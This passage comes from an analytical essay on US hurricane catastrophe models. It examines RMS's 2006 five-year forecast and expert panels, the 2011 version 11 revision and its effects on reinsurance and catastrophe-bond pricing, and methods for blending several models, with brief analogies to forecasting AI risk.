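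The cost reached homeowners in several ways. State Farm, one of the largest US home insurers, added $1.5 billion to its potential hurricane losses as a "frequency adjustment". It then needed more reinsurance from its parent company, and its Florida customers faced a 47% rate increase. Allstate, another large insurer, kept its long-term model but raised the model's loss estimates by 41%, nearly the same increase as at companies that had switched models.

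Neither of the other vendors thought the science was strong enough to promote a five-year forecast heavily. Karen Clark, who was still running AIR, urged A.M. Best to reconsider. Both vendors still released five-year versions in 2006, though AIR told its clients that it considered only the long-term version credible. Clark later reported in an article for the Society of Actuaries (2009) that AIR and RMS had each raised their estimate of average annual losses across the country by 40%, and EQECAT by about 36%.

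The three vendors agreed almost perfectly. They had separate software, but they shared experts, a storm record and a strong commercial reason to offer what A.M. Best was using. Emanuel and Elsner, half of RMS's panel, had also reviewed AIR's method. AIR's increase relied on a five-year forecast of ocean temperatures, and it fell to 16% when AIR dropped that forecast in 2007.

### Where the $82 billion came from

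St. John reports that the new model opened an $82 billion gap between the money the whole insurance industry had and the money it needed. The calculation starts with a confidential presentation in which an RMS officer said the model raised the expected cost of a major US hurricane by $55 billion, then applies the model to A.M. Best's two-hurricane test.

Two hurricanes that each cost $55 billion more would add $110 billion, so the calculation presumably included an offset, perhaps for tax or existing reinsurance. St. John does not explain the difference.

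The panel's new storm rates are unlikely to account for the whole $55 billion gap. If the $55 billion refers to the 100-year loss, as the stress test suggests, and the new rates raised that loss by at most 25%, the old loss would have had to be at least $220 billion for the rates alone to explain the gap. That is more than five times what Katrina cost insurers. Much of the $55 billion more likely came from the other changes in the same release. The gap also depended on A.M. Best's choice of test, because a test based on a single hurricane would have required less capital under the same storm rates.

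St. John acknowledges that Florida's premiums would have risen even without RMS, because Katrina had already convinced insurers that hurricanes were getting worse. The four scientists gave insurers a numerical estimate to go with that belief.

### Florida's objections

Florida lets insurers use a catastrophe model to set home insurance rates only after a state commission approves it. When RMS submitted the five-year version, the commission's reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen its scientists, why it had invited so few and what it had asked them. They also objected to the model's reliance on years with warm seas and could not verify that the elicitation was an acceptable technique, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007). RMS withdrew the model in May 2007. In June, it announced that the commission had approved a version based on the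 plain average since 1900, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007).

Hemant Shah, the chief executive of RMS, thought Florida was suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. RMS also said that a model built by Florida's public universities gave higher losses than any private model. If so, a model could produce high estimates without the Bermuda panel. But the reviewers' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether RMS had used a sound method to get its number, and high losses from another model don't show that it had.

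Their decision came about a year after the price increases and did not stop reinsurers from using the five-year forecast. Florida's insurers could not use the forecast in their own rate filings, but they still had to buy reinsurance from companies that believed it.

### Thirty-nine models and 210 tiddlywinks

RMS had promised to review its forecast every year. In October 2006 it enlarged the panel to seven, including three of the original four, and showed them statistical models its own staff had developed. The new panel's rates were within 1% to 2% of the old ones on most measures. A third panel in 2007 reviewed a range of models, and RMS again left its rates unchanged, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Estimates Hurricane Activity Rates to Be Above Average for 2008* (2007). These reviews did not independently confirm the original rates, because RMS kept some of the same people and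 supplied the models.

For the October 2008 panel, RMS hired Tony O'Hagan, a British statistician who specialises in eliciting expert opinion. Seven scientists met in a Miami hotel to judge 39 forecasting models that RMS had chosen. Each scientist distributed 30 tiddlywinks among the models according to their confidence in each. RMS then combined the models' forecasts, weighting each by the number of tiddlywinks its model had received.

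Pielke, who was on this panel, afterwards replaced the experts' weights with random numbers and got nearly the same forecast. He wrote that he and his colleagues seemed to be worth no more to RMS "than a bunch of monkeys".

A simplified calculation shows why. An earlier set of 20 RMS models, described in Pielke's 2009 paper, gave landfall rates from 8% below the long-run average to 43% above it. If 39 models were spread evenly over that range and seven people scattered their 210 tiddlywinks among them at random, the combined forecast would be about 17.5% above average, and 95% of the time it would fall between roughly 15% and 20%. To get a very different answer, the experts would have to agree to put most of their tiddlywinks on models at one end of the range.

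The test shows that RMS had largely determined the result when it chose the models. It does not prove that the experts knew nothing, because a panel that sincerely thought all 39 models about equally good would also produce something close to the simple average. Pielke thought the list was biased upwards, and the climatologist Judith Curry, who was also there, had no confidence in any of the models. RMS said that panellists were free to choose the long-run average, but Pielke said the company had strongly discouraged this.

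RMS chose the experts and the questions in 2005, and in 2008 it also controlled the possible answers, even though it had brought in a respected statistician and a more careful procedure. Anyone who asks experts to weigh a list of models or scenarios for an AI disaster could run Pielke's test before publishing, to see whether the experts' judgement changes the result.

The 2008 panel lowered the expected rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. St. John says the risk fell by a third, but the rate fell by only 11%, while its increase over the long-run average fell by about a third. Weighting the models at random gave almost the same forecast, so the drop was probably due more to the new list of models than to scientists changing their minds.

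The market was slower to adopt the lower rate than the higher one. In December 2008 RMS described the new results as "consistent" with earlier ones. It gave clients the lower figures in a confidential report the following April, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. RMS denied treating the two changes differently and said both followed the same timetable. But a broker at Towers Watson told St. John that many companies disregarded the reduction. Pielke saw at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, because many of RMS's customers benefited when forecasts exceeded the historical average.

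### What happened from 2006 to 2010

Four hurricanes struck the United States in those five years, one in 2007 and three in 2008. None was major, and none hit Florida.

Clark, by then running KCC, was checking her competitors' work. She began with a long-run average of about $10 billion a year in insured hurricane losses and raised it by each vendor's percentage. For RMS, that gave $14 billion a year at first. RMS later reduced its percentage, which brought its five-year total to $67.2 billion, compared with $60.4 billion for AIR and $68.2 billion for EQECAT. Actual losses over the same period were $15.2 billion, as PropertyCasualty360 reported in January 2011.

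The comparison is less damaging to RMS than it seems, because the old long-run average would have given $50 billion, which was also more than three times the actual figure. RMS's forecast was $52 billion too high and the long-run average was about $35 billion too high, so most of RMS's error came from good luck with the weather that neither method could have predicted.

Totals like these depend on very few storms. Pielke puts average hurricane damage since 1900 at $11.3 billion a year, including uninsured losses, but damage was below $1.2 billion in half of those years. Pielke (2011), in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, quotes Clark's report as saying that insured losses were minimal in four of the five years. In November 2009, Pielke (2009) calculated that the forecast would still succeed on his measure if insured losses reached $23 billion in 2010. About 6% of years since 1900 had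 been that bad. One large hurricane in Miami could therefore have made the forecast a success on this measure without making it any more skilful.

### Could five years refute the forecast?

RMS had said from early on that its critics were judging too soon. *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (Pielke, December 2007) contains a reply from Robert Muir-Wood, the company's chief research officer, who argued that two years without hurricane losses were not enough to support a scientific conclusion. In 2010 RMS told St. John that a single five-year lull did not disprove its forecast either.

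It is possible to test this defence by counting landfalls, which avoids the problem of one storm dominating the total. If hurricanes arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k hurricanes is:

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The RMS forecast of 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year gives an expected total (m) of 10.5 over five years. The long-run average of 1.7 a year gives 8.5.

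| Outcome, 2006 to 2010 | RMS forecast | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Expected landfalls | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Chance of exactly four | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Chance of four or fewer | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| Chance of no major landfalls | 1.1% | 3.7% |

Four landfalls were unlikely under either rate, but they were about 3.2 times as likely under the long-run average. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. It rises to about 4.2 if we also consider that none of the four was major. Both ratios should be somewhat lower if hurricanes cluster in some years, as we would expect because of El Niño.

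A ratio of 3.2 should change people's minds only moderately. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end up 76% confident in the long-run average. Someone who began 90% confident in the RMS forecast would still be 74% confident in it. So RMS was right that five years could not refute its rate, although the evidence counted against it.

However, the defence that five quiet years prove little about landfalls also weakens the case for having changed the rate, because two violent seasons prove little too. RMS could fairly answer that it had relied on eleven years of high activity across the whole Atlantic, but the link between Atlantic activity and US landfalls was the weakest part of its argument.

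If the true rate is 1.7, it would take about 70 years on average for landfall counts to favour it over 2.1 by twenty to one. RMS replaced its five-year forecast every year, so no version could be tested for that long. Clark agreed with RMS that five years was too short to judge a forecast, and told PropertyCasualty360 that this was why she objected to five-year forecasts. Her argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to depart from the long-run average, though it doesn't show that the average was correct, since the climate may have changed.

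### Replacing the panel with a scoring rule

RMS skipped its annual panel after the quiet season of 2009, and by autumn 2010 it had stopped using panels to set the landfall rate. *Uncertainty in Hurricane Frequency* (Nielsen, 2013) describes the method RMS used instead. Nine statistical models, including the long-run average, each forecast the rate for every five-year period from 1950 to 2010 without using data from that period. The most accurate model for each period gets a point, and each model's share of the points becomes its weight in the final forecast.

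This is an improvement, because an outsider with the models and the storm record could reproduce the weights. But the years 1950 to 2010 contain only about twelve separate five-year periods, which is very little evidence for ranking nine models. Pielke compares the problem to a scam in which someone sends football predictions to 65,536 people, half naming one team and half the other, and each week writes again only to those who received a correct prediction. After eight weeks, 256 people have seen eight correct predictions in a row. With enough hurricane models, one will also have a good record by luck.

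RMS also still chose the candidate models. In 2013, after several more years when the Atlantic was active but few hurricanes reached land, it added four models that allow the proportion making landfall to change. The 2005 cross-check had fixed that proportion at 27%.

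## The 2011 hurricane model revision and its effect on prices

On February 28, 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, which included the new scoring rule and changed almost everything else. It raised the estimate of the industry's 100-year loss by about half, and many people expected reinsurance prices to jump as they had in 2006. By January 2012, prices had risen much less than the new estimates implied, and many insurers were still deciding which parts of the model to trust.

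### What Hurricane Ike exposed

Hurricane Ike struck Texas in September 2008 and cost insurers far more than their models had estimated. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues*, a 2012 slide deck, lists this "model miss" among the reasons for the 2011 model revision.

RMS collected detailed claims from Hurricane Ike worth more than $2 billion. Kistler (2011), writing for RMS in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*, reports that roofs had failed in weaker winds than engineering principles and building codes predicted. But modeled losses fell short of claims partly because some insurers' portfolios undervalued apartment buildings by as much as 40% to 50%. If RMS raised its damage functions to match those claims, the model would overestimate losses for an insurer that had since corrected its records.

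The old model also weakened hurricanes too quickly after landfall. According to RMS slides attached to the minutes of the Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission's *Full Commission Meeting* (2011), the old version estimated that winds as strong as those Hurricane Ike carried inland would hit the same places less than once in 500 years. This is weaker evidence against the old model than it seems, because a large country has many places where such a rare wind could occur. If the United States had fifty inland areas with roughly independent storms, one of them would get a 500-year wind about every ten years.

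RMS had better evidence from a weather simulation covering more than 1,000 years of hurricane landfalls, with about 40 times as many storms as the historical record. It combined the simulated storms with real observations to estimate how fast different kinds of storm weaken in different regions, and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal.

The company also replaced its model of storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. The old one used only the storm's strength at landfall, so it failed to capture cases like Katrina, which had weakened to category 3 by then but still brought a category 5 surge. Finally, the five-year forecast put major landfalls 39% above their long-run rate, compared with 22% in the previous version, according to Lloyd's illustrative review of version 11, *External catastrophe Model validation* (2012). The total number of landfalls in the forecast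 hardly changed.

### Which changes raised the total

Liberty Mutual Reinsurance estimates that the industry's 100-year loss rose by 51%. The storm forecast accounts for about 30 percentage points of that rise (59% of the increase), storm surge for about 13 (26%), and wind and building damage together for about 8 (15%). The Ike claims and the inland winds, which took up much of RMS's presentations, therefore added the least.

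The model changes moved a great deal of estimated risk from one place to another. After the Louisiana meeting, RMS sent the state its estimates for six states, which used long-run storm rates and excluded storm surge. The table combines homes and businesses.

| State | Average annual loss, version 10 ($m) | Version 11 ($m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 7,405 | 6,969 | −6% |
| Texas | 1,166 | 2,109 | +81% |
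| Louisiana | 703 | 1,058 | +50% |
| Alabama | 335 | 228 | −32% |
| Mississippi | 270 | 249 | −8% |
| Georgia | 97 | 168 | +73% |
| **Total** | 9,976 | 10,781 | +8% |

The release moved loss estimates in opposite directions for insurers of houses in Texas and insurers of houses in Alabama. One reinsurance broker told PropertyCasualty360, "Basically, this makes Ohio a coastal state." Leader's Edge's *A Mighty Wind* (2011) reports that loss estimates rose by 20% to 100% for most portfolios that RMS analysed, but that the broker Marsh put the extremes at −50% and +300%.

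Some of the inland changes were large in percentage terms but small in dollars. In Caddo Parish, in far northwestern Louisiana, expected hurricane losses rose by 8,402%, from almost nothing to seven cents a year per $1,000 of insured property. In RMS's hypothetical example, the increase would add 4% to the total premium.

Florida's commission, the strictest state reviewer, approved the new wind model, but Lloyd's points out that the commission does not review surge or the five-year forecast. About 85% of the increase in the industry's 100-year loss therefore came from parts of the model the commission had not examined.

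### Why a bond's risk can double when losses rise by half

Investors in catastrophe bonds saw a larger change than insurers did. Peter Nakada, who ran the RMS business that served these investors, writes in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011) that the expected loss on hurricane bonds doubled on average. Expected loss is the share of their money that investors should expect to lose in an average year.

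Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 50% is the change in the size of a loss at a fixed probability. Bond investors care about the change in the probability of a loss of a fixed size, because a bond has a fixed trigger.

Suppose the yearly chance of a loss greater than x falls as x rises, in proportion to x^(−1.7). If a new model makes every loss 1.5 times as large, a loss now exceeds x whenever the old estimate exceeded x ÷ 1.5. The new chance is therefore:

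(x ÷ 1.5)^(−1.7) ÷ x^(−1.7) = 1.5^1.7 ≈ 2 times the old one

A bond with a 1% yearly chance of being triggered now has a 2% chance. Investors usually lose more of their money as losses climb from the trigger to an upper limit. The chance of losses reaching each level in that range also doubles, so the expected loss doubles.

The multiplier depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance reports that a loss of the old 100-year size became 150% more likely, making it a 40-year loss. That would require an exponent of about 2.3 instead of 1.7.

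Doubling the number of storms, at the same cost each, would have produced almost the same new curve as making every storm 50% more expensive. An insurer that compared only the old and new curves could not tell which change had occurred. It would need reinsurance that pays out several times a year if storms were more frequent, but a higher reinsurance limit if they were more expensive.

### Three vendors revise the same risk

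AIR had released version 12 of its own model in June 2010. According to *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, the new version changed estimated average annual losses by between −21% and +62% for the broker's clients whose contracts renewed in January 2011. EQECAT's revision, the last of the three, lowered estimated losses by about 15% through changes to its wind model. Guy Carpenter was not surprised that this update was relatively minor, because EQECAT had already raised its estimates to allow for the claims from Katrina.

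In 2006, all three vendors had raised their estimates by nearly the same amount. This time their estimates diverged, even though they started from the same storm record. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's comparison shows that RMS raised the rate of major landfalls in eastern Florida by 61% to reflect warmer seas, while AIR raised it by 13%. Users could learn more about the uncertainty from this disagreement than from the agreement of 2006.

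### A slower reaction than in 2006

Rating agencies had helped to spread the 2006 forecast, so insurers watched them closely. In January 2011 A.M. Best told Guy Carpenter that it would give insurers no grace period. By June, Kistler was quoting the agency as saying, "Model change alone does not change ratings." RMS had good reason to pass on the milder message, but Kistler also reported that higher model output had not yet caused any downgrades of RMS clients.

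Bonds had less protection. S&P warned in April that it might downgrade 16 hurricane bonds because of version 11, although one of its analysts admitted to "a lot of uncertainty about the model", Artemis reported. S&P downgraded six of them in July, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Downgrades 6 Cat Bonds; Removes 10 from Negative CreditWatch* (2011). It then downgraded five more bonds, bringing the total to 11, according to Artemis' *S&P downgrades five more catastrophe bonds on hurricane model update*. S&P relied on the vendor that had originally modelled each bond, so, as Nakada points out, two identical bonds could have different ratings because RMS had modelled one and AIR the other.

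Michael Kerner, who ran Zurich's corporate insurance business in North America, called S&P's warning "silly" because the bonds covered the same property as the day before. He made the same complaint about his own portfolio in Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). His complaint is only half right, because a rating depends on what is known about a risk and can change when the risk has not. But the new knowledge has to be reliable, and S&P acted on one vendor's opinion when the other two vendors disagreed.

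Louisiana's officials asked why RMS's model now rated Alabama's buildings as less vulnerable than Louisiana's. RMS suggested building codes and climate but could not be specific. Someone remarked that the company had been "off by 50% last year". RMS would not say it had been wrong, but said it now had more claims data and better science. RMS had not yet asked to use version 11 in Louisiana.

Bond investors did not demand higher returns when version 11 raised estimates of expected loss. Before version 11, a typical bond paid a safe interest rate plus 5% a year plus twice its expected loss. Nakada found that recent bonds paid 5.1% above the safe rate plus 0.9 times the expected loss under version 11. A bond whose expected loss had doubled from 1% to 2% therefore still paid about 7% above the safe rate. Investors seemed to trust models to rank bonds by risk but not to estimate how large the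 risk was.

Nakada argues that investors had always charged extra in case the models were wrong, and that this extra was enough to cover the changes in version 11. It is just as possible that investors did not believe version 11. The prices fit both explanations, and RMS would naturally prefer the first.

Many insurers that used RMS stopped issuing hurricane bonds for the season. Only four deals of any kind, worth $592 million, closed from April to June, the quietest second quarter since 2005. Guy Carpenter adds that some hurricane bonds had to pay at or above the top of their advertised range to find buyers, so demand was probably weaker than the unchanged prices suggest.

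Insurers and reinsurers adopted the model piecemeal. By October 2011, RMS was reporting that 90% of its clients had adopted it, but adoption seems to have meant running the software more than accepting all its results. Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) says that many insurers kept the long-run storm rate and refused to use the default surge settings. Reinsurers generally did not run the model "with all switches on" either.

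### How much of the price rise came from the model

At the January 2011 renewals, when most reinsurers and their clients agree new contracts, prices for a given amount of US property risk fell by 6% to 10%, even though AIR's new version was already in use and RMS had published a rough idea of the increase in its own loss estimates. In 2006, by contrast, reinsurers had started raising prices to reflect a new model months before its release. The main difference was how much capital reinsurers had. They had just lost heavily to Katrina when they raised prices for the 2006 contracts, but they entered 2011 with about $20 billion more capital than usual.

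Earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand, American tornadoes and Australian floods cost insurers about $70 billion in the first half of 2011, the most expensive first half-year on record. Reinsurers' spare capital fell by half. Prices rose by 5% to 10% in June and July. A Munich Re executive told PropertyCasualty360 that large American clients were paying over 10% more, due "in no small part" to version 11.

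The broker Guy Carpenter compared those summer prices with the risk estimated by two versions of the RMS model. Prices had risen by 5% to 10% relative to the risk in version 9, but had fallen by 15% relative to the risk in version 11. This implies that version 11's estimate of the risk in those contracts was 24% to 29% higher than version 9's. Prices had therefore risen by only a fifth to a third as much as the estimated risk, and some of that rise may have been due to the disasters rather than the model.

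The disasters surely contributed to the rise in prices. In the parts of Asia that had suffered losses, prices rose dramatically, though the new American hurricane model played no part there. Elsewhere in Asia they were flat or falling. No similar comparison isolates the model's effect, because the model reached the American market in the same few months as the losses.

Many expected the full effect on prices in January 2012, after companies had time to study the model, and PropertyCasualty360 had forecast double-digit increases. But Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the broker Towers Watson found overall changes of between −5% and +5% in American property and casualty reinsurance, with larger increases for clients that had suffered disaster losses. Aspen Re, a Bermuda reinsurer, reported rises of 7.5% to 15% for larger American property insurers, so some increases did reach double digits.

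Aspen Re's president, James Few, told PropertyCasualty360 that the effect of version 11 was "noticeable, but not dramatic", and expected it to grow as insurers discovered they needed extra reinsurance. Robert Hartwig, an economist who headed an industry information body, thought people had overestimated the model's influence. Guy Carpenter attributed January's prices more to reinsurers' willingness to take on risk than to version 11.

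According to slides from Liberty Mutual Reinsurance, the market takes one or two years to adopt a "harsher" model but adopts a "lighter" one immediately. That fits 2011 but not the earlier episode, when companies accepted the higher hurricane forecast and then ignored a reduction. The market seems to adopt higher estimates quickly when it is short of capital and rating agencies insist, and slowly when capital is plentiful.

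### Should a good model ever change this much?

RMS answered that it had to report what it found. Its senior vice president, Ryan Ogaard, told PropertyCasualty360 that "you can't tone [the findings] down" just because clients find them hard to deal with.

Its rivals saw a commercial opening. Ming Lee, chief executive of AIR, told Insurance Journal (2011) that a dramatic change should be a red flag unless the vendor had very good explanations for it. Lee later said in PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Model Conversation* (2012) that a robust model "should not require dramatic updates". Yet AIR's version 12 had raised estimates of some clients' average annual losses by as much as 62%.

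A vendor can also easily keep its model's estimates stable without making them accurate, by ignoring new claims data or spreading a large correction over several releases. If RMS had kept its old estimates of inland wind speeds to spare its clients a sudden change, Texan insurers would have continued to hold too little capital.

Lee's condition about good explanations is more useful than the slogan, and RMS met it for some changes but not for others. RMS could use physics to explain the slower weakening of storms over land, and could test it against observed storms. Its new wind map also agreed with one that American civil engineers had published separately in 2010. Hurricane Ike is a less convincing test, because RMS had used the Ike claims to build the model.

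The case for the new storm forecast was much weaker. The forecast was the largest part of the revision but had the least new evidence behind it. No major hurricane had struck the United States from 2006 to 2010, yet RMS nearly doubled the percentage by which it expected major landfalls to exceed their long-run rate. The increase came from a new way of weighting forecasting models, not from new landfalls. Guy Carpenter questioned RMS's advice to use the forecast and said this was the first time its own checks had led it to contradict vendors' recommendations.

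### What the revision implied about the old estimate

In 1999, the broker Guy Carpenter estimated how wrong an American hurricane model might be. For an insurer with business across the country, it gave a 68% chance that the true 100-year loss lay between 50% and 230% of the model's figure. Guy Carpenter (2011) recalled this estimate after version 11 came out, and thought that later models had narrowed the range. But the range would have had to narrow a great deal to exclude a 50% increase.

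A rise of 50% is less than half a standard error from the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as equal errors. Version 11 should therefore have surprised only people who had treated version 10 as nearly exact.

The modelling firm for one of the first catastrophe bonds gave a 90% range of only ±20% around its estimate, according to slides by Guy Carpenter (2011). That range covered the randomness of storms but not the possibility that the model was wrong. The actuary David Miller resampled the storm record to account for its shortness and got a 90% range of 50% to 250% of the estimate.

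Revisions can therefore be used to check the stated uncertainty of both hurricane models and forecasts of AI progress. If revisions regularly move an estimate outside its published range, the range was too narrow. Small revisions are weaker evidence that the range was wide enough, because two versions of a model share most of their data and assumptions, and comparing them does not reveal the errors they share.

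Louisiana's officials asked RMS whether its estimate was likely to rise again, and RMS replied that it could not say. That is the right answer for an honest estimate, because a vendor that has good reason to expect its next figure to be higher should raise the current one.

### Making a version change less disruptive

RMS gave its clients about a year's notice. It described the new methods in spring 2010, said in October which way modeled losses would move, and published figures in November. For a time, then, clients were still using estimates that RMS expected to raise.

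The advance figures also misled people. RMS had calculated them from a database of the whole industry's property, and few insurers saw changes close to them. Coastal property dominated the database in Florida, and the broker Guy Carpenter called the guidance for that state "virtually worthless to most insurers". AIR's guidance had failed in a similar way. It predicted double-digit falls in average losses on homes in Florida and Texas, but very few of the broker's clients saw any fall from the change of model.

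Running the old and new versions on the same portfolio separates the effect of the new model from changes in the insured property. RMS did more than 130 such analyses for clients, but gave no insurer or broker a trial copy before the release. An earlier trial would have shown how unrepresentative the database was. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the terms of some bonds required the latest RMS model on the market, which ruled out a gradual change.

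Insurers also need a breakdown of the change by cause, since otherwise they can only accept or reject a new version whole. With a breakdown, an insurer could use RMS's new inland winds and still reject its storm forecast. AIR Worldwide later published such breakdowns routinely. Its *Update to Touchstone Re Loss Estimates* (2020) corrected a labelling error in the component figures within a month, which was possible because users could check them.

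Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Change* (2018) advised particular care with revisions that greatly change the losses expected from frequent events. Insurers have plenty of claims from such events, so they can compare both versions of the model with what they paid. They have almost no claims from 100-year hurricanes, so they must judge a revision to those losses by the vendor's reasons for it.

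## How insurers blend models and allow for what the models miss

In 2011 RMS raised its American hurricane estimates sharply while EQECAT lowered its own, so an insurer that licensed both models had two conflicting estimates for the same houses but still needed one figure when it bought reinsurance. Insurers in this position often blend models, combining the outputs of several into one estimate. Two insurers can give the same two models equal weight and still get very different loss estimates, depending on how they combine the outputs. The method matters even more for AI disasters, where one forecaster's probability can be hundreds of times another's.

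### Three ways to blend two models

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example, which has 1,000 simulated years from Model A, licenses a second model, Model B. Model B has the same storms at the same rates but estimates higher losses. It puts the loss from the severe city hurricane at $1,200 million instead of $500 million, from the severe countryside hurricane at $800 million instead of $300 million, and from the moderate hurricane at $400 million instead of $150 million.

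Severity blending averages the two models' losses at each return period. The 100-year loss is $300 million in Model A and $800 million in Model B, so an equal blend gives $550 million. Calder, Couper and Lo (2013) call this the common approach in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, slides that summarise their 2012 paper for the British actuarial profession.

Frequency blending averages the two models' probabilities at each size of loss. The yearly chance of losing at least $500 million is 0.5% in Model A and 1% in Model B, so the blend gives 0.75%.

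An insurer can also mix the models' simulated years. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) gives one model a weight of 70% by taking 7,000 years at random from that model's 10,000-year catalogue and 3,000 from the other's. To blend Models A and B equally, the insurer can keep all 2,000 of their simulated years, and the 20th-largest loss is then the 100-year loss. Mixing years gives the same curve as frequency blending but keeps the individual storms.

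| | Model A | Model B | Severity blend | Frequency blend or mixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year loss | $150m | $400m | $275m | $150m |
| 100-year loss | $300m | $800m | $550m | $400m |
| 200-year loss | $500m | $1,200m | $850m | $800m |
| 400-year loss | $500m | $1,200m | $850m | $1,200m |
| Average annual loss | $8.3m | $16.8m | $12.55m | $12.55m |

The frequency blend gives lower losses than the severity blend up to the 200-year loss and a much higher loss at 400 years. It keeps Model B's worst storm at half its original rate, whereas the severity blend replaces that storm with an $850 million one that neither model contains. A reinsurer that covers losses above $900 million would expect never to pay a claim if it used the severity blend, but to pay about once in 400 years if it used the frequency blend.

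Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for adding up a company's exposure, partly because it keeps a set of events. An insurer needs those events to work out which of its policies a single storm would hit and what its reinsurance would then pay. In their view, frequency blending also treats each model as possibly right, so the final curve reflects the uncertainty between them, whereas severity blending produces a compromise that is meant not to be badly wrong. If one model gives 100 and an equally good one gives 200, then 150 is a sensible guess, though almost certainly not the true figure.

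Even "50-50 frequency blend" is ambiguous, because the insurer could take a geometric mean (the square root of the product of two numbers) instead of an ordinary one. Model A gives no chance of a $1,200 million loss, so the geometric mean would be zero for that loss, and the blend would leave out Model B's worst storm.

Mixing years also has drawbacks. If the insurer draws 3,000 of Model B's 10,000 years at random, it will get six of that model's 20 worst years on average, but it could get two or ten. RMS notes that the weights cannot vary by return period. They cannot easily vary by region either, because a storm that crosses from Florida into Georgia would have to belong to two different blends.

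Many insurers license only one model, and they can adjust its storm rates or losses themselves. Reinsurance News, citing the broker Guy Carpenter, uses the word "bend" for making such adjustments.

### Choosing the weights, or choosing the answer

In *Catastrophe Model Blending* (2015), Mao, an actuary at the insurer State Farm, recommends setting each model's weight by testing it against the historical record, the latest science and the company's own claims. She also warns that past losses are not enough to calibrate estimates of the most extreme losses, so weights based on ordinary storms may not suit 200-year storms.

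A narrow uncertainty range is a poor reason to trust one catastrophe model over another. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2013) compares four models' estimates of the 100-year hurricane loss on Florida homes, which ran from $47.5 billion to $62.1 billion. AIR's 95% range was $48.4 billion to $52.7 billion, which excluded the central estimates of the other three models. EQECAT's was $17.9 billion to $103.2 billion. The vendors were almost certainly measuring different kinds of uncertainty. Statisticians often weight estimates by the inverse of their variance, which here would give AIR about 130 times the weight of RMS, because RMS's range was eleven times as wide.

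An insurer can also discreetly get the figure it wants by choosing the weights. In the two-model example, a severity blend with equal weights gives a 100-year loss of $550 million. If the insurer switches to frequency blending and gives Model A 70% of the weight, the figure drops to $300 million, and the insurer can still truthfully say that it uses two models. Mao reports that the rating agency S&P wanted at least two models for catastrophe bonds because it worried about "model shopping". Requiring a second model makes shopping harder, but doesn't prevent it if the insurer can choose the weights.

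A.M. Best therefore starts from a straight average and expects an insurer to justify anything else. American insurers have used 50-50 blends in their rate filings, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society presentation, though Florida's regulator did not allow blending. Equal weights leave less room for manipulation, but the insurer still chooses which models to include.

Calder and colleagues want the weights backed by independent evidence and approved by a committee with balanced membership. They find the adjustments that underwriters make for individual accounts harder to police. In its good-practice guidance, *Catastrophe Risk Operational Framework (CROF)*, Lloyd's expects well-run firms to challenge important expert judgements by comparing them with alternatives, and the best firms to check how accurate their past judgements were. It would also help to fix the weights before anyone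 runs the company's own portfolio through the models, so that nobody knows which choice would cost the company less. Rerunning the blend with random weights, as Pielke did with RMS's hurricane panel, would show whether the weights change the result enough to matter.

### Why a fourth model adds so little

The earlier formula for correlated forecasters applies to models too, and it can be rewritten to show how much error remains. Suppose n models are equally good, each with an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n², which simplifies to:

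s² [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

With four models and r = 0.8, the bracket is 0.85. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by only about 8%. It would halve if the four models had independent errors. At r = 0.8, even an unlimited number of models would cut the error by no more than 11%.

The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure r directly for 100-year losses without knowing the true losses. But Guy Carpenter pointed out in 2011 that using several models doesn't fix the short historical record that all the modellers share. Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011) reports that Guy Carpenter put the plausible range at 60% to 190% of the modelled loss for a national portfolio, and at 25% to 430% for a small area. If r were 0.8, averaging four models would narrow the national range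 only to about 63% to 182%.

Economists' forecasts are easier to check because growth and inflation figures come out every quarter. Diebold, Mora and Shin's *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) found that most of the benefit of averaging professional forecasters comes from the first five to ten. The formula also assumes that errors cancel out on average, but they may not. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that professional forecasts do not scatter symmetrically around the true value.

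Adding a weaker model is riskier when the models' errors are highly correlated. Latchman (2014), writing for AIR, warns that blending a good model with a poor one can make the result worse. AIR had a commercial reason to give this warning, but the arithmetic supports it. If two models have independent errors, an equal blend beats the better model as long as the weaker model's typical error is no more than 73% larger than the better one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the limit is about 11%. Calder and colleagues accept that an insurer should use one model alone if it is clearly superior. In RMS's *A Weight on Your Mind* (2013), they recommend blending where there are "wide legitimate disagreements" between models.

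Blending models makes most sense where they disagree for good scientific reasons, and least where they draw on the same storm record and differ mainly in quality. If insurers all use the same blend, blending does not protect them from failing together.

### The view of risk and the losses that no model contains

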